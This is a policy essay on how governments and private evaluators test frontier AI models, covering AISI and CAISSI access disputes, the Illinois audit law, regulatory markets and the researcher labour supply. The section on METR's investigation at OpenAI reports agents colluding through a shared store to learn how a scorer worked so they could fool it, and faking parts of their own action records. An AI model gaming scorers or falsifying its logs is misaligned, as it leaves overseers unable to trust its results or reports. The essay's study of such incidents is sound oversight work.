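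In early September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the report in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and limited it to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

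A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. This reasoning has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American power stations and hospitals, and their operators need time to fix them before the model spreads. Each additional organisation that holds a copy, or has access to one, also gives thieves another target.

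But AISI works closely with the security agencies of an American ally, so letting it test a model probably added little risk compared with releasing the model to many American organisations. Keeping the model from AISI would also have hurt the US, because finding weaknesses in an American model helps its developer protect American users. The request also put the US, whose civilian testing centre has $10 million a year, ahead of a country whose centre, AISI, has eight times as much, although other US agencies can test models.

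On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap in access was longer for Anthropic, because it had withheld at least one model before the first report.

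If a developer gives testers two or three weeks with a new model, a gap of 17 days could use up nearly all of that time. AISI could still test the model after release, but by then customers would depend on it and the developer would find it harder to withdraw.

A British law requiring access could have bound OpenAI and Anthropic as companies doing business in Britain and would have given them a reason to refuse an informal request from the White House, but it could not have overridden an American order forbidding them to share a model abroad. Such an order is quite possible. Bloomberg reported that the US government had earlier in 2026 blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

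### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can legally compel developers to cooperate. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of a year's sales would be about $2 billion.

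These enforcement powers began to apply only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how the Office will use them. The Act also doesn't require developers to get the Office's approval before releasing a model. The Office can punish a company whose model breaks the rules, while AISI can look for problems earlier but can't make the company fix them.

### CAISSI and the White House

The American testing centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI.

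The centre lost two directors in 2026. The first started in April and was gone within days, and the second resigned a few months later. The head of the standards agency has since also served as acting director. These details come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News in November.

CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why the centre's public reports on AI safety had suddenly ended. The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, also reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

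Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. The Associated Press found no example of this, but if CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has happened. They also can't tell whether a test was thorough, or whether CAISSI has repeatedly warned a developer about the same flaw.

The Associated Press compares this with car safety. The US government crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and uses them to set national standards. Buyers can choose a safer car, and a manufacturer with a bad result has a reason to improve the next model. An unpublished AI evaluation can still help the developer and the security agencies, but it puts no public pressure on anyone.

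AISI has also changed directors. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was director when he wrote *Our 2025 year in review*, and Henry de Zoete had the job by September 2026. But AISI kept publishing, including about its own accident.

### Secrecy, closeness to power and a statute

Some secrecy in government testing is reasonable. A report on an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and test questions soon lose their value once published. AISI leaves the details of its work on dangerous science out of its published research agenda. These concerns justify withholding particular questions and findings, or delaying a report until the developer has fixed the problem, but they don't justify withholding every report.

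There is even less reason to keep the testing procedure secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unreleased. After the legal group Protect Democracy sued, the government handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these records revealed the framework only "very partly". Publishing which risks the government tests for, and who decides when a model is too dangerous to release, would not teach anyone how to build a weapon.

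A second reply to CAISSI's critics is that reporting to the White House could bring it more attention and money. Britain's experience offers some support for this. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI, and AISI's directors were able to take a warning directly to the top of government in November 2026.

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November. Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of MPs the next day, and the government published all four pages. The letter says that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, De Zoete and Burnikell are "highly uncertain" but believe that on the current course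 AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

The letter is blunter about existing safeguards, saying there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is an expert judgement, not the result of a particular test. But the people who wrote it have no product to sell, and they run a body that has examined more than 30 models and found weaknesses in every system it tested.

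Burnham responded by asking AISI to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and by setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. A technical report on AISI's website would probably not have led to this much action in a day.

The warning also suited the prime minister. Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency, and he had already promised to put AI at the top of its agenda. A prime minister who had just campaigned on an AI boom might have ignored the letter. Access to a country's leader gives a testing body influence when the leader wants to hear its findings, but it also makes the body easier to silence when they are unwelcome. The body therefore needs the right to publish without permission.

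AISI also seems to have been less attentive to Parliament than to the prime minister. A parliamentary committee studying AI and the workforce asked AISI for a meeting in July 2026. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. This may only reflect a heavy workload and poor scheduling, but a body that answers mainly to ministers has less reason to respond quickly to anyone else.

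A statute could protect a testing body from some of this pressure. The House bill would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISSI, because Congress would have to change the law. That alone would not have prevented the problems of 2026. To address those, a law would need to give the director a fixed term, require the centre to publish its findings, and let someone outside the White House decide on security exceptions. Congress could still underfund the centre, but it would have to do so in public.

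AISI needs similar protection, since it is a directorate of a government department and has no legal power to obtain models. Burnham announced four principles on 30 November, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says only that he has asked companies to be transparent and is offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so a company could still decline.

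Legal powers might make developers less helpful. AISI gets unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards off, from companies that cooperate voluntarily. A company that had to cooperate might involve its lawyers and hand over only what the law required. A government can reduce this problem by writing the most important kinds of access into the law, including access to versions without safeguards and enough time to test them. Developers could still volunteer more, as they do now, but they couldn't withdraw the required access because a report had embarrassed them or another government had asked them to wait.

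## Private evaluators compared with government testers

Like AISI and CAISI, several private organisations test frontier models from outside the companies that build them. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends private auditing partly because it would not depend entirely on governments having the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. But private testers need funding, and it often comes from the companies they test.

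### A model of public and private provision

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny ask when a government should do a job itself. They start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. A contract with a private prison can set the price and the basic service, but it can't anticipate every way the company might save money, such as hiring less qualified guards.

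In their model, the person running a service can put effort $e$ into cutting costs and effort $i$ into improving quality. Cost cutting saves $c(e)$ but does $b(e)$ of damage to quality, while improvements are worth $\beta(i)$ after their own costs. A private contractor chooses $e$ and $i$ to maximize

$$c(e) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(i) - e - i$$

and a government employee maximizes

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left[c(e) - b(e) + \beta(i)\right] - e - i$$

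The contractor controls the service, so it can cut costs without asking the government and keep all the savings. It ignores the damage from these cuts because the public bears it. To get paid for an improvement that isn't in the contract, it has to negotiate with the government, and they split the gain equally. The government employee needs permission for both cost cuts and improvements. The symbol $\lambda$ stands for the share of an idea's value that the government can't get without that employee, so an employee who is easy to replace has little to gain from a good idea.

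Suppose a tester could save $100,000 by running fewer trials, but the public would lose $80,000 from missed dangers. A contractor would gain the full $100,000, while an irreplaceable government employee would gain $10,000, half of the $20,000 net benefit. If the tester instead found an improvement worth $100,000, either of them would get $50,000. An employee would get only $25,000 if the government could obtain half of the improvement's value without them.

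Private provision is always cheaper in the model, but its quality can be higher or lower than that of public provision. Public provision is better if cost cutting does a lot of damage, as long as improvements don't matter much or government employees have nearly as much reason to make them as contractors do. If employees are irreplaceable, public provision is better when each dollar saved does more than 33 cents of damage. If the government could get half the benefits of their work without them, the threshold rises to about 63 cents. These thresholds assume that effort to cut costs and effort to improve quality are equally productive, and that the benefits of each grow with the square root of the effort.

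### What a testing contract can specify

Some AI testing is easy to describe in a contract. The first product of CAISSI's research partnership with Scale, a company that builds AI tests, was a chemistry test called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, and experts wrote 600 questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models. The best models got roughly 67% right, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. A government can check a finished set of questions before accepting it, so there is little harm in letting a company write them. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so CAISSI has a good reason to run the test itself.

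An open-ended search for dangerous abilities is much harder to specify in a contract. The contract can require 500 attempts at each task, but not that testers try hard to draw out the model's abilities or follow up strange results. A tester that skips this work can still deliver a respectable report, and nobody may notice until something goes wrong. The damage could also far exceed the money saved. Hart and colleagues exclude such cases from their main analysis by assuming that cost cutting always saves at least as much as it destroys, so that analysis probably understates the case for government testing of the worst risks.

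A test that worked on last year's models may be of little use on this year's, so testers need new methods, which favours private testers. But the people who can invent good tests are scarce and hard to replace, which makes $\lambda$ high and narrows the private advantage. The model also leaves out employees who work hard because they want to prevent a disaster, and AISI's output suggests that some of its staff do.

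Politics can bias the choice between private and government testers in either direction. Hart and colleagues show that corrupt officials will contract out too much, because they can sell the contracts, while officials who want to reward public-sector unions will contract out too little. The White House's pressure on CAISI is a different problem, but it is also a reason to have some testers outside the government.

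Competition strengthens the case for private provision if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere when it falls. It may weaken that case in AI testing, because a developer choosing an evaluator may prefer the one that finds the fewest problems. The model assumes instead that the buyer is the government and wants good work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has had this kind of market since 1996, when its High Court required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report on a two-year experiment to improve it.

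The audit system already had safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. Yet plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take and analyse the measurements, which suggests that some auditors were not taking them all.

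The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning. Auditors knew that the chance of such a back-check was 20%.
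- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading met the legal limit, many with invented readings just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so the change came from the incentives and not from choosing more honest auditors.

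Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned how much they polluted. An honest AI audit would have less effect in a country where no regulator can act on it.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped independently of the other changes. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

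AI testing differs from pollution auditing in at least two ways. An auditor with 15 plants, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, has a 96% chance of facing at least one. For an evaluator with three AI developers as clients, the chance would be only 49%, so a government would need to check a larger share of the work. Back-checks would also be harder to interpret. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent teams can get very different results from the same model if one uses better tools. A government would have to publish minimum methods before it could punish an evaluator for a low score.

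### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed.

Honest mistakes explain part of this, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the rating agencies' incentives also played a role. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that both assessed bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that handled new business, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had better information than some of its published ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where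 the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business to lose.

Reforms have mostly kept the basic arrangement. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, and a later federal law limited the other services they could sell to companies they rated, but the borrower still chose the agency. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

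### METR and Apollo Research

METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known private evaluators of frontier models, have dealt with the money problem in opposite ways.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, money from AISI, and a small contract with the EU AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it does accept free access to their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, but it now refuses donations from employees of frontier companies.

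Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It charges clients a market price. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), no fee may depend on the result, clients may not also give it grants or investments, and staff with a financial interest in a client must stay out of that client's evaluation. These rules prevent direct payment for a good result, but a client can still take its business elsewhere after a bad one.

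Apollo also began with philanthropic money, including a $2.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explains that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. The company raised money from investors, started building software to monitor AI coding agents, and reserved a board seat for a director who can put the mission ahead of other considerations. But if Apollo sells monitoring software to a developer whose models it also tests, it has a second reason to keep that customer happy. For the same reason, American law limits the other services that accounting firms can sell to the companies they audit.

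Both groups depend on developers for access. For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review confidential evidence. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published, but METR says they had no editorial control. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. According to its *All Governances Papers*, one reason is that models can recognise when someone is testing them, so evaluators need to examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

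### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much a private evaluator can find out and how much that depends on the company. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a hacking test. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store.

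Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed more at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it, than at stealing the answers. Agents also found a way to fake parts of the record of their own actions, and succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts the team examined. This is a problem for anyone who tests AI agents, because those records are often the main evidence.

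OpenAI originally invited the team for two days, then invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The extra time improved the findings. For example, the team had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. Even so, three people couldn't read roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

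METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded its investigation, its planned repairs and a later break-in to its systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it.

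METR acknowledges in a footnote that it was aware its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. So a tester that takes no money from AI companies can still have a reason to go easy on them, because it needs them to invite it back.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The reader wrote that if companies won't grant this access voluntarily, the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. That seems right. METR's report was worth having on these terms, but the company under investigation should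 not decide which questions the investigators may ask.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois has begun to make access compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its audit requirement begins a year later and applies to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires an independent audit.

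The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with expertise in the safety of frontier models. The bill's definitions do not cover "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a company like Apollo could sell monitoring software to a developer and then audit that developer.

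The table compares these rules with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | Central pool | The developer |
| Limit on repeat audits | Three years in a row | Random draw | None |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | 20% chance | None required |

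Illinois has therefore adopted something close to the system in which 29% of reports were false. AI auditors may be more honest because there will be few of them and a scandal would ruin their reputations, although the rating agencies also had reputations to protect.

The audit also checks only whether a developer has published a safety framework that covers the required topics and follows it. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. The auditor can see all the documents it reasonably needs, though the developer can require it to read them on site without taking notes. The act does not expressly mention access to the models themselves.

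The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the audit rule begins to apply to a company, and $3 million for later violations. A public report of serious failings would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

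The state could fix the main weakness fairly easily. The act already allows the state to charge large developers fees to cover its administrative costs. An amendment could let it collect the auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Companies would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't dismiss an auditor they disliked.

### The UK's assurance market

The UK is trying to build up the private testing industry before requiring anyone to use it. The government uses the term "assurance" for services that check whether an AI system is trustworthy. In its September 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, it promised a consortium to work towards a recognised profession, a framework of the skills that profession needs, and an £11 million innovation fund. The fund is for research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation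 Fund* (2026).

Much of the £11 million innovation fund may go to a public body. In January 2026 the government gave £10.5 million to the National Physical Laboratory, a state-owned measurement institute, for a new Centre for AI Measurement. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes the centre as a central pillar of the fund. If the £10.5 million comes out of the fund, only £500,000 remains for everyone else. That might still be a sensible use of the money, because reliable measurements are a public good that competing evaluators would undersupply, and a measurement institute has no AI model to sell.

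The plan for a profession looks less promising by itself. Gujarat's auditors had degrees and certificates but still filed false reports when their customers wanted them. Training improves honest work but doesn't give anyone a reason to report bad news. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify firms that meet them. This would work best if the government or the infrastructure operator hired the tester, because both would suffer from a false report.

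Other customers have the same interest. techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now ask for assurance evidence and that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. An insurer that has to pay for an accident wants to know about a flaw before it sells the policy. Insurers could therefore do for AI testing roughly what investors did for the second rating agency, but only for harms that someone has insured, and the worst disasters may be too large to insure.

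### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a bigger role for private testers in 2019. In their scheme, called a regulatory market, the government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private companies to enforce it. Each AI developer has to buy regulation from one of these companies, which might be able to demand audits, impose fines or revoke the developer's licence. The companies compete for customers, which should encourage them to find cheaper and better ways to detect danger.

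*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay such regulators. In its main example, a good regulator spends 1 unit more than a bad one and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, while a bad one never does. Developers can see how hard their regulator is trying before deciding whether to take safety precautions.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails because developers behave well when they face a good regulator. That regulator then has nobody to catch and can't recover the extra costs of regulating well. Regulators learn to stop making the effort, and developers go back to neglecting safety.

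Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives". The government pays every regulator, but takes the money back if it later discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe developer. With a payment of 1.2 units, a good regulator whose customers behave well comes out 0.2 ahead. A bad regulator loses its payment and ends up with nothing. In general, the payment $g$ has to satisfy

$$g > \frac{k}{1-p^2}$$

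where $k$ is the extra cost of being a good regulator and $p$ is a bad regulator's chance of catching an unsafe developer. If $p$ is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. If bad regulators catch half of unsafe developers by luck, it has to be a third higher, because they keep their payments more often.

A payment can also be too large. In the main example, once it passes about 2.8 units, good regulators make money even if every developer stays unsafe. They then keep slowing developers down even when, in the model, speed is worth the risk. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation, and limiting it is their main reason for preferring a regulatory market to direct government regulation. In their simulations, a government regulator prevents more unsafe behaviour but overregulates much more.

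That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The simulated government always investigates at full strength, even where regulation does no good, while private regulators can give up. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it. A developer that moves four times as fast by skipping precautions, with a 50% chance of disaster, does twice as well on average as a safe one, so the gamble counts as good for society. When the researchers add harm to outsiders worth 20% of the benefits of getting the technology early, regulation becomes much more worthwhile and larger payments become reasonable. The model also has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that learn by copying successful competitors, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models.

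The result about bounties seems more robust, because it depends only on developers responding to scrutiny. It applies to an evaluator's reputation as well as its fees. If evaluators win recognition and contracts mainly by catching unsafe models, an evaluator that deters its clients from unsafe behavior will appear to have achieved nothing.

Vigilant incentives also require someone to find out what the private regulators missed. Bova and colleagues therefore want governments to keep their own strong monitoring capacity, and describe regulatory markets as a complement to government regulation. AISI could do this monitoring if it had a legal right to examine the same models.

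A harder problem is that developers would choose their regulators. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to those they think will judge them favourably. Assigning regulators at random, as in Gujarat, would stop this, but it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. A government could instead assign the work itself and give more of it to evaluators whose results hold up best in back-checks, so that they still compete, but on accuracy rather than for developers' approval.

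## Scarce staff and computing power, and mechanisms used together

Government testers, private evaluators, grant-funded researchers and frontier developers all recruit from the same small group of people. If that group can't grow quickly, part of any new safety money will go to higher pay for people already doing the work.

### Higher pay instead of more research

The economist Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from a simple identity. If research needs only people, spending on it is

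$$E = N \times w$$

where $N$ is the number of researchers and $w$ is their average pay. Suppose total funding for AI safety rises by 20%, from $100 million to $120 million, and competition for staff pushes pay up by 10%. The amount of work done then rises by a factor of 1.20 / 1.10, or about 9%. At the old rate of pay, that extra work would have cost $9 million. The other $11 million goes into higher salaries, so the funders pay about $2.20 for each extra dollar's worth of research.

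Romer treats this as a separate problem from additionality. A company might spend every dollar of a subsidy on new research posts, but if it fills them with people from other labs, the country gets no more research than before.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, estimated the size of the effect in the United States by comparing federal research spending with scientists' pay in a large household survey from 1968 to 1994. Most research spending is salaries, and the number of scientists changes little when pay rises, so a significant fraction of any extra government money went into higher pay. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. A programme that seemed to produce $140 million of extra research may have produced about $100 million. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*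 (1999) reported that most of the money went into salaries, a stronger claim than the one in Goolsbee's own summary.

His clearest case is the defence build-up of the early 1980s. Between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. By Goolsbee's estimates, which Romer cites, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, got no such raise. Companies without government contracts also had to pay their physicists more, so they could afford less research. Similarly, a grant that lets an AI safety nonprofit raise its salaries could make it harder for AISI to keep its staff.

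*The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment* (Thomson and Jensen, 2010) is more favourable to subsidies. It uses data from 25 countries between 1980 and 2005, and counts researchers instead of spending so that higher pay isn't mistaken for more research. Tax relief that cut the cost of employing a researcher by 10% increased the number working in companies by about 3%. A 10% rise in government-funded research at companies increased the number by only 0.8%, and that gain did not last. The count doesn't measure whether companies also hired better researchers, in which case some of the higher pay would have been worthwhile.

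The supply of AI safety researchers may respond to higher pay faster than the supply of physicists did, because an engineer who already works on AI can switch to safety in months, while a student needs years to become a physicist. If higher pay attracts that engineer away from capability research, the money does some good even if it looks like a pay rise. But developers can respond by raising the salaries they offer, and they have more money than any safety funder.

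In the longer run, governments can train more people, which is why Romer favours fellowships and training grants over research subsidies. Immigration is quicker. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US citizens earning American science and engineering doctorates rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 a year, while the number of foreigners earning them doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Funding also has to last long enough for new researchers to build a career. The US government finished doubling the NIH budget in 2003 and then held it roughly flat, so students who had started a doctorate during the boom finished it after the growth had ended.

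### Pay and hiring at AISI and CAISSI

AISI pays well for a British government body. Most of its offers for technical jobs fall between £65,000 and £145,000, or roughly $87,000 to $194,000. It gets around the normal pay scale with a "technical talent allowance". In an AI Security Institute advertisement for research scientists, the most senior grade pays £125,000 to £135,000, but only £68,770 of that is base salary and the allowance makes up the rest. The employer also contributes about 29% of the base salary to a pension. *Director AISI*, the institute's advertisement for its top job, offered £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior researcher can earn more than the bottom of the director's range.

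US civil service rules cap most salaries at just under $200,000, which presumably limits what CAISSI can offer most of its experts. Frontier developers pay much more. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs at over $300,000 a year, not counting company shares that could be worth more than the salary.

AISI could afford to match those salaries. Raising 100 technical staff from $181,000 to $300,000 would cost about $12 million a year, less than a third of the extra money the government promised in October 2026. But AISI couldn't match the shares, and developers might bid higher. CAISSI couldn't afford to match the salaries, because 33 researchers at $300,000 each would use up its entire budget, leaving nothing for computing.

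Special hiring rules help with speed more than with pay. British civil servants must normally win their jobs in open competition. Ministers can bring in specialists without a competition for up to two years if the Civil Service Commission agrees, according to *Civil Servants*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Gould, 2025). The Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing whom AISI appointed for 24 months in April 2025 under a temporary exception of this kind. The list also covers secondments, in which another organisation lends an employee, even when the person won the place in open competition.

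A secondment lets AISI borrow a university researcher who wouldn't give up a permanent post. Secondments from AI companies are riskier, because the person may soon return to a business that AISI tests.

In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) approached the Civil Service Commission, the recruitment regulator, about its hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the people AISI wanted as among the most heavily recruited in their fields. AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But the lower levels of security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from California on a two-year appointment may therefore leave just as they become eligible for secret work. Not every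 role needs vetting, but roles that involve tests only a government can run often will.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower pay, while Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving says government institutes have struggled to keep staff. Both could be right, since two-year appointments make it easier to hire people but harder to keep them.

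### Computing power and model access as subsidies

AI systems now do some of the work that safety researchers used to do. METR's team at OpenAI, for example, left much of its reading to AI agents. If agents can run most of an experiment, a group of ten researchers may need more computing power or better models before it needs an eleventh person.

Nobody seems to have measured how far the shortage has moved in this direction. People still have to choose the questions and check the answers. More agents could make good reviewers scarcer, since they would produce more results to check.

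Money for computing should be less vulnerable to Goolsbee's problem, because a safety programme that rents $10 million of computing is too small to affect the price, whereas one that hires 50 alignment researchers may well affect their pay. Romer argues that a government that wants more equipment in research should subsidize the equipment directly. In American universities in the 1990s, equipment took only 5% to 7% of research spending, so most of a general subsidy went to other things. Thomson and Jensen found weak evidence that companies hire slightly fewer researchers when equipment becomes cheaper. That effect would be helpful in a field short of researchers, although it would normally disappoint a government trying to create research jobs.

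The UK already provides free computing for AI research in general. Sovereign AI offers selected start-ups up to 1 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs) in the UK's public supercomputers. At $2 an hour, this is worth about $2 million, more than the largest standard grant from the Alignment Project. It would keep 114 chips busy for a year, which is enough for many safety experiments, but a training run on 10,000 chips would use it up in about four days. The UK government is also offering a new Fundamental AI Research Lab up to £40 million over six years plus computing worth tens of millions, so the computing may be worth as much as the cash.

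A safety version would have to provide resources that fit the type of research. Researchers who study a model's internals need chips and a copy of the model to run on them. Credits for a developer's paid service buy only the model's answers, so they don't help with that work, but they suit a team that wants AI agents to write code or search for flaws. Testers need early access to unreleased models, which they can't buy unless the developer agrees.

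Subsidies in kind do not guarantee additional safety work. If a group had already budgeted $2 million for computing power and then gets it for free, it can spend that money on something else, including salaries. Computing power can also train more capable models as easily as it can test them, so somebody still has to review how the recipient plans to use it.

### Mechanisms that share the same experts

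A government that pays outsiders for safety work still needs its own experts. A prize or a purchase commitment needs a judge whom both sides trust, and a tax credit needs someone to decide which research counts as safety. AISI or CAISI could do either job, but that would take staff away from testing. A tax credit is easy to administer only if nobody checks the claims. If 1,000 companies and research teams claimed a safety credit and an expert spent two days on each claim, the reviews would occupy about nine people full time.

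Public testing bodies in turn depend on the private sector for access to unreleased models and for some of their tests, while private evaluators use AISI's Inspect software.

The mechanisms can support each other, but a government that starts them all at once will draw its grant reviewers, prize judges, auditors and testers from the same few hundred people. It would do better to build up a testing body first, because the other mechanisms need that body's judgement, and to start with subsidies that require little of it, such as computing power for academics who have already passed a grant review.

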